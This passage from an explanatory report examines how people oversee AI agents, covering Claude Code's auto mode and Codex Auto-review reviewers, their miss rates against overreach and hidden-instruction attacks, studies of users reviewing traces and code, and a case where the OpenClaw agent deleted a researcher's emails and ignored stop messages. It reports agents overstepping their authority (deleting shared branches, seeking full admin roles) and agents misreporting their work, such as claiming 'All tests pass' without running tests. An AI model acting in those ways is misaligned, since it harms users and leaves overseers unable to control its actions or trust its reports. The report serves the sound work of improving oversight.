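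Rules about consequences also depend on software that can recognise those consequences. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 classify 100 unfamiliar tools from their descriptions and inputs, and it agreed with human reviewers on the main type of action for 90% of them. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on such classifications failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Yan assigned the categories in the experiment by hand, so these errors did not affect the participants.

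### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode spares the user from both writing rules and answering most prompts. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code handles each action the agent proposes:

1. If the user has a rule for the action, Claude Code normally follows it, whether it says to allow, ask or block.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review, apart from some protected files.
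3. The automated reviewer checks almost everything else, including shell commands and network requests. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, affect systems it does not recognise or seem to follow hostile instructions the agent has read.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list so that the agent may try it again.
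5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. It resumes once the user approves an action.

Edits within the project skip review because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script, do not apply in auto mode because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the reviewer.

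Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in Git). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case inside the company, somebody asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic says the reviewer blocked the attempt because the role allowed more than the person had asked for.

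The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a file could sway the decision. But the reviewer also lacks the facts in those results. At step 4 of the billing job, it would see a request to put things right with customers and a command that credits everyone who changed plans in March. It might block the command for changing live data, but without the customers' records it could not tell that 340 of them were owed nothing.

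Users can also set limits in the conversation. If the employee writes "wait until I've checked the emails", the reviewer should block sending them until the employee lifts the limit. But the reviewer rereads this instruction from the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code summarises older messages. Anthropic recommends a blocking rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

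Auto mode changes how approvals work and also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who turns it on to avoid routine prompts may therefore lose useful questions too, such as "Did all 400 customers pay twice?", which would have prevented the error in the billing job.

### How often the reviewer was wrong in early 2026

Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode in March 2026. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

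The reviewer first makes a quick decision, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. The quick decision alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. With the second step, Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce false alarms from 85 to 4 per 1,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's shared history. People can misjudge this too, but the user knows what they meant by the request.

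These figures are for an early version, and Anthropic has since changed both the reviewer's model and the information it receives. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### Auto mode in real use

Claude Code's auto mode launched as an option on 24 March (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 7 August Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and *PSA* (Hall, 2026) confirmed that the change took effect on 14 August. By 28 September, version 2.1.283 had extended the default to every plan and cloud provider (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the next week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans.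 Users can still choose another mode, and organisations can turn auto mode off.

To justify the August change, Anthropic cited its study of 1,053 testers and a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

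This supports auto mode, but less strongly than it appears to, because the two percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Then about six in 10,000 manual sessions and seven in 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would have no advantage. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind.

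Auto mode was also still optional, so users may have chosen it for safer work. But auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and would make the lower figure more impressive. All the sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Assigning the mode at random and grading a sample of all sessions would settle most of these doubts.

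### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Unlike auto mode, it builds on the sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox but has to ask before doing anything outside it, such as contacting a website or changing a file elsewhere on the computer. A second agent answers in the user's place. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

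Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280, which needed no review. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who therefore answered 3 requests instead of 720. These numbers depend heavily on the kind of work and how the sandbox is set up.

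| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, edits in the project folder and actions the user's rules allow | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results |
| What happens after a block | The agent looks for another route | The agent looks for a safer route or asks the user |
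| When repeated blocks stop the agent | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

Codex's reviewer could do better on the billing job, because it might see from the customer records that most of the 400 had paid only once. But it would also read any misleading text in those results, including the agent's own false conclusion. It is an open question which design makes fewer mistakes of this kind. Because Codex relies on the sandbox, a shell command that deletes useful files in the project could run without review, while Claude Code's reviewer would normally check it.

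A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer considers this approval but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests from real sessions and denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach. It therefore rarely gets in the way, but the approval rate is weak evidence of safety because OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved, and users may approve things they shouldn't. The denial rate is not comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's reviewer caught in March, because Anthropic used real cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and never checks harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

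Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 720 attempts to mislead each agent with hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap seems to come from the models rather than their reviewers. Without a reviewer, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that the test left out each company's own browser protections and that OpenAI updated Auto-review afterwards.

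### Decisions that stay with the user

Wang and colleagues argued in spring 2026 that software could not replace people in these decisions. One reason was that none of the 21 products they examined used a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That reason is now out of date because auto mode and Auto-review have spread. Their other main reason still holds. Some decisions, such as whether to give all 400 customers a goodwill credit, depend on information the user has never given the agent, and a better model cannot supply it.

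Users can combine these controls to keep such decisions for themselves. In Claude Code, a rule that requires a prompt still applies in auto mode. The billing employee could let the agent repair and test the code without interruption, block access to the live database until they have seen the list of customers, and require a prompt before any email goes out.

People still need to answer the few remaining prompts carefully, and seeing fewer prompts may not be enough to make them do so. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules saw 7 fewer prompts on average than people who approved everything, but let more overreach through.

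## Can people notice a mistake in time to interrupt or rewind?

The less often an agent asks for approval, the more it relies on its user to interrupt it or rewind its work, and users do either only if they notice that something is wrong. Interrupting helps only before the agent has finished the harmful steps. Users can rewind hours later, but that reverses only the effects that a checkpoint covers.

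Suppose the billing agent sends one apology email every two seconds, so 400 emails take a little over 13 minutes. An employee who notices the error after one minute can interrupt the agent with 370 emails unsent. After lunch, the employee can still rewind the agent and reverse unspent credits, but rewinding doesn't recall sent emails, so the employee has only those 13 minutes to stop any of them.

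Most agent actions appear to be reversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified a large sample of tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's 21.5% was a share of tools rather than calls, and agents probably call harmless tools most often. Even so, if each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of 100-action runs would include at least one irreversible action.

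### Do experienced users supervise better?

The same study, published on 18 February, examined how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops.)

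Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it runs, so they can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they wanted. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have supervised differently from the start. The comparison covered accounts opened since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had run about five a day.

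The reasons for interrupting also vary. In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had all the help they needed. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they corrected the agent or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns, but it is not known how many turns needed this.

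Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced users as encouraging. Both may be, but if so, the number of interventions alone can't show whether people supervise well. The study establishes that experienced users behave differently, but only a test with planted errors could show whether they also supervise better.

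This question matters more now that auto mode is the default, because new users start without most approval prompts, before they have practiced judging when to interrupt.

The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%). This suggests the model can recognize some of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

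### What people miss in a trace

Someone who checks an agent's work may still miss the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first seems to draw on the same sessions as the earlier Magentic-UI study with the pizza, recipe and ticket tasks. The pizza order was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the ticket prices in 10 of 12. In six of the ticket runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

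Whether people noticed a mistake also depended on timing. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the billing job would look reasonable too,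 because the job's five steps are the right ones in the right order.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and tried it on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the averages they report:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
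|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they did not find more of them. More worryingly, people using it felt just as sure after accepting a wrong answer as after accepting a correct one. With the ordinary trace, they felt less sure after accepting a wrong answer, so their doubts were a useful warning. Each average for wrong answers comes from only 11 judgements, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

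The checklist's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Listing assumptions seems more promising, and participants liked it. The billing employee needs to question the statement "Everyone who changed plans in March paid twice". But the software would have to identify it as an assumption, and the billing agent had recorded it as a finding.

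### Running tests without finding the defect

People can also test the result instead of reading the trace. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

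In one task, which resembled the billing job, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Their reviews ended as follows:

| How the review ended | Cases |
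|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked further, but not for any particular risk | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In most of the 43 failures, people never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five, they had the evidence on the screen and misread it. Telling them to check more would probably have done little, since nearly all of them ran extra checks. They needed to know what to check, which was much harder in some tasks than in others. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in the hardest task.

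Confidence was again a poor guide to success, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures. Activity was not much better. Participants who fixed a defect spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of that time went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring attention by clicks and keystrokes could therefore misclassify careful users as inattentive.

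Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents was not associated with success. This is some reason to doubt that the experienced users in Anthropic's study had become better at spotting errors just by using Claude Code a lot. However, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people review finished code, not how well they interrupt an agent.

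A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second result comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success can restore misplaced trust. If it can, that would be a problem for people supervising agents, because agents succeed most of the time.

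Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how well their first three solutions had done. They made extra checks as often as before but chose better where to make them. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but an application could try something similar by showing users the errors they previously let through.

### Can a user trust the agent's own summary?

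Many users read only the agent's message describing what it did, not the trace or the code. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of tool calls in thousands of real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical final message made four claims. On average, the message referred to about one action in eleven.

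A summary has to leave out some actions to stay short, but the reader can't tell whether the missing actions were routine. A sparse summary is also a weak warning sign, because the messages were nearly as complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code as in the others.

The researchers then compared the order of actions in the agent's plan, its log and its final message. When the agent had followed its plan, the message tended to match the log. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan rather than the log. A user who approved a plan and later reads a similar summary could easily conclude that the agent had followed it. The comparison used only six broad categories of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it shows that the message's overall sequence of actions departs from the log, but not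 that its individual statements are false.

Some of the agents' statements were false or at least unsupported. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. It is unclear how common this is. The model that matched claims to logs found no support for 35% of them, but it agreed poorly with a person who checked a sample by hand. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the figure.

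A summary is therefore a reasonable guide to what the agent believes it did, but weak evidence that it succeeded. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark any claimed result that no logged action verified. Software could also write the factual part of the summary directly from the log. In the billing job, "400 accounts credited" would be more useful than the agent's statement that it had "credited the affected customers".

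### Feeling in control

An interface can also show users the state of their applications instead of the agent's steps. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface that lists what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show. A separate model checks new screenshots before the software marks a task as complete. The billing employee could specify that customers who paid only once must keep their current balance, without knowing how many there were.

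In one study, 37 people each used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. They rated their control over recovery at 5.6 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.6 with the chat, and their trust at 5.5 and 4.4 respectively. Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two people used it a total of four times with the chat. Most of the TaskVM rollbacks came in tasks that did not require one, so people evidently wanted the function.

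But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their study does not test whether people can actually recover from an agent's mistakes. Participants watched recordings of the same agent runs in both conditions, and an operator steered them back to the script when they did something it did not cover.

The researchers did score whether each participant's own intervention was right. At the end of the task, 18 of 35 scored interventions passed with each interface. However, 36 of the 37 participants passed with exactly one of the two interfaces, which would be very unlikely by chance. Something in the design, perhaps which task went with which interface, probably determined much of the score, so the equal totals aren't good evidence that the interfaces work equally well.

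A separate benchmark tested whether software could recover without human involvement. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for it. It remains untested whether a person would notice the need for a rollback, choose the right point and end up with the right result. The confidence ratings in the trace study are a reason not to treat people's feeling of control as evidence that they would.

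### Stopping an agent that does not obey

Sometimes a person notices a mistake immediately but cannot stop it. This happened to Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab and the safety researcher in Yan's example. In February 2026, she was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to manage her email when it began deleting messages without asking. In posts quoted by PC Gamer (2026) and Krebs on Security (2026), Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini", the computer running the agent.

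Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, and she had become overconfident. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the much larger real inbox made the software summarise older parts of the context. If so, her instruction to confirm may have been lost in the summary.

OpenClaw did have a stop command. A reply to Yue's post explained that sending "stop" by itself aborts the agent's work. Her screenshots, as PC Gamer describes them, show "do not do that" and several longer messages containing "stop", but never the word alone. The software apparently passed these to the agent as ordinary messages.

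In its next release, OpenClaw (2026) added "please stop", "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to its list of stop commands, along with equivalents in other languages. A command still worked only if it was the whole message, so someone who typed "stop, that's my real inbox" would presumably have had the same problem as Yue. A longer list makes users more likely to type a phrase that works, but they should not have to guess which words will stop the agent while their email is disappearing.

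Both of Yue's protections, the instruction to confirm and the messages telling the agent to stop, depended on a language model reading text and acting on it. A reliable stop control has to act on the harness, which runs the tool calls. If the harness stops running new ones, the agent can't take further actions, even if it has misunderstood or forgotten the message or would otherwise have finished the job first. The Escape key in Claude Code works this way. Yue's experience suggests that the same control should be available as a button on every device where a user can start or follow the work.

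TaskVM's pause control handles actions that the model is still choosing when the user steps in. Pausing stops the run at the current step. The software numbers each version of the user's instructions and moves to the next number when the user pauses and changes the goal. If the model then returns an action based on the old instructions, the software discards it because it has the old number. TaskVM stayed within the limits on pausing and stopping in all 36 benchmark trials.

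As Yang and colleagues point out, this does not reverse anything the agent has already sent. It also may not stop everything still waiting to be sent. If the billing agent handed all 400 emails to a mailing service in a single call, the service would keep sending them after the agent had stopped. To prevent that, the stop control could also cancel jobs the agent had started elsewhere, or the service could hold large mailings for ten minutes before sending the first message, which would give the employee time to cancel.

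Interrupting the agent also leaves the work half done. If the employee stops it after 30 emails, the application should list who received one, so the company knows whom to contact and the agent does not email the same people twice.
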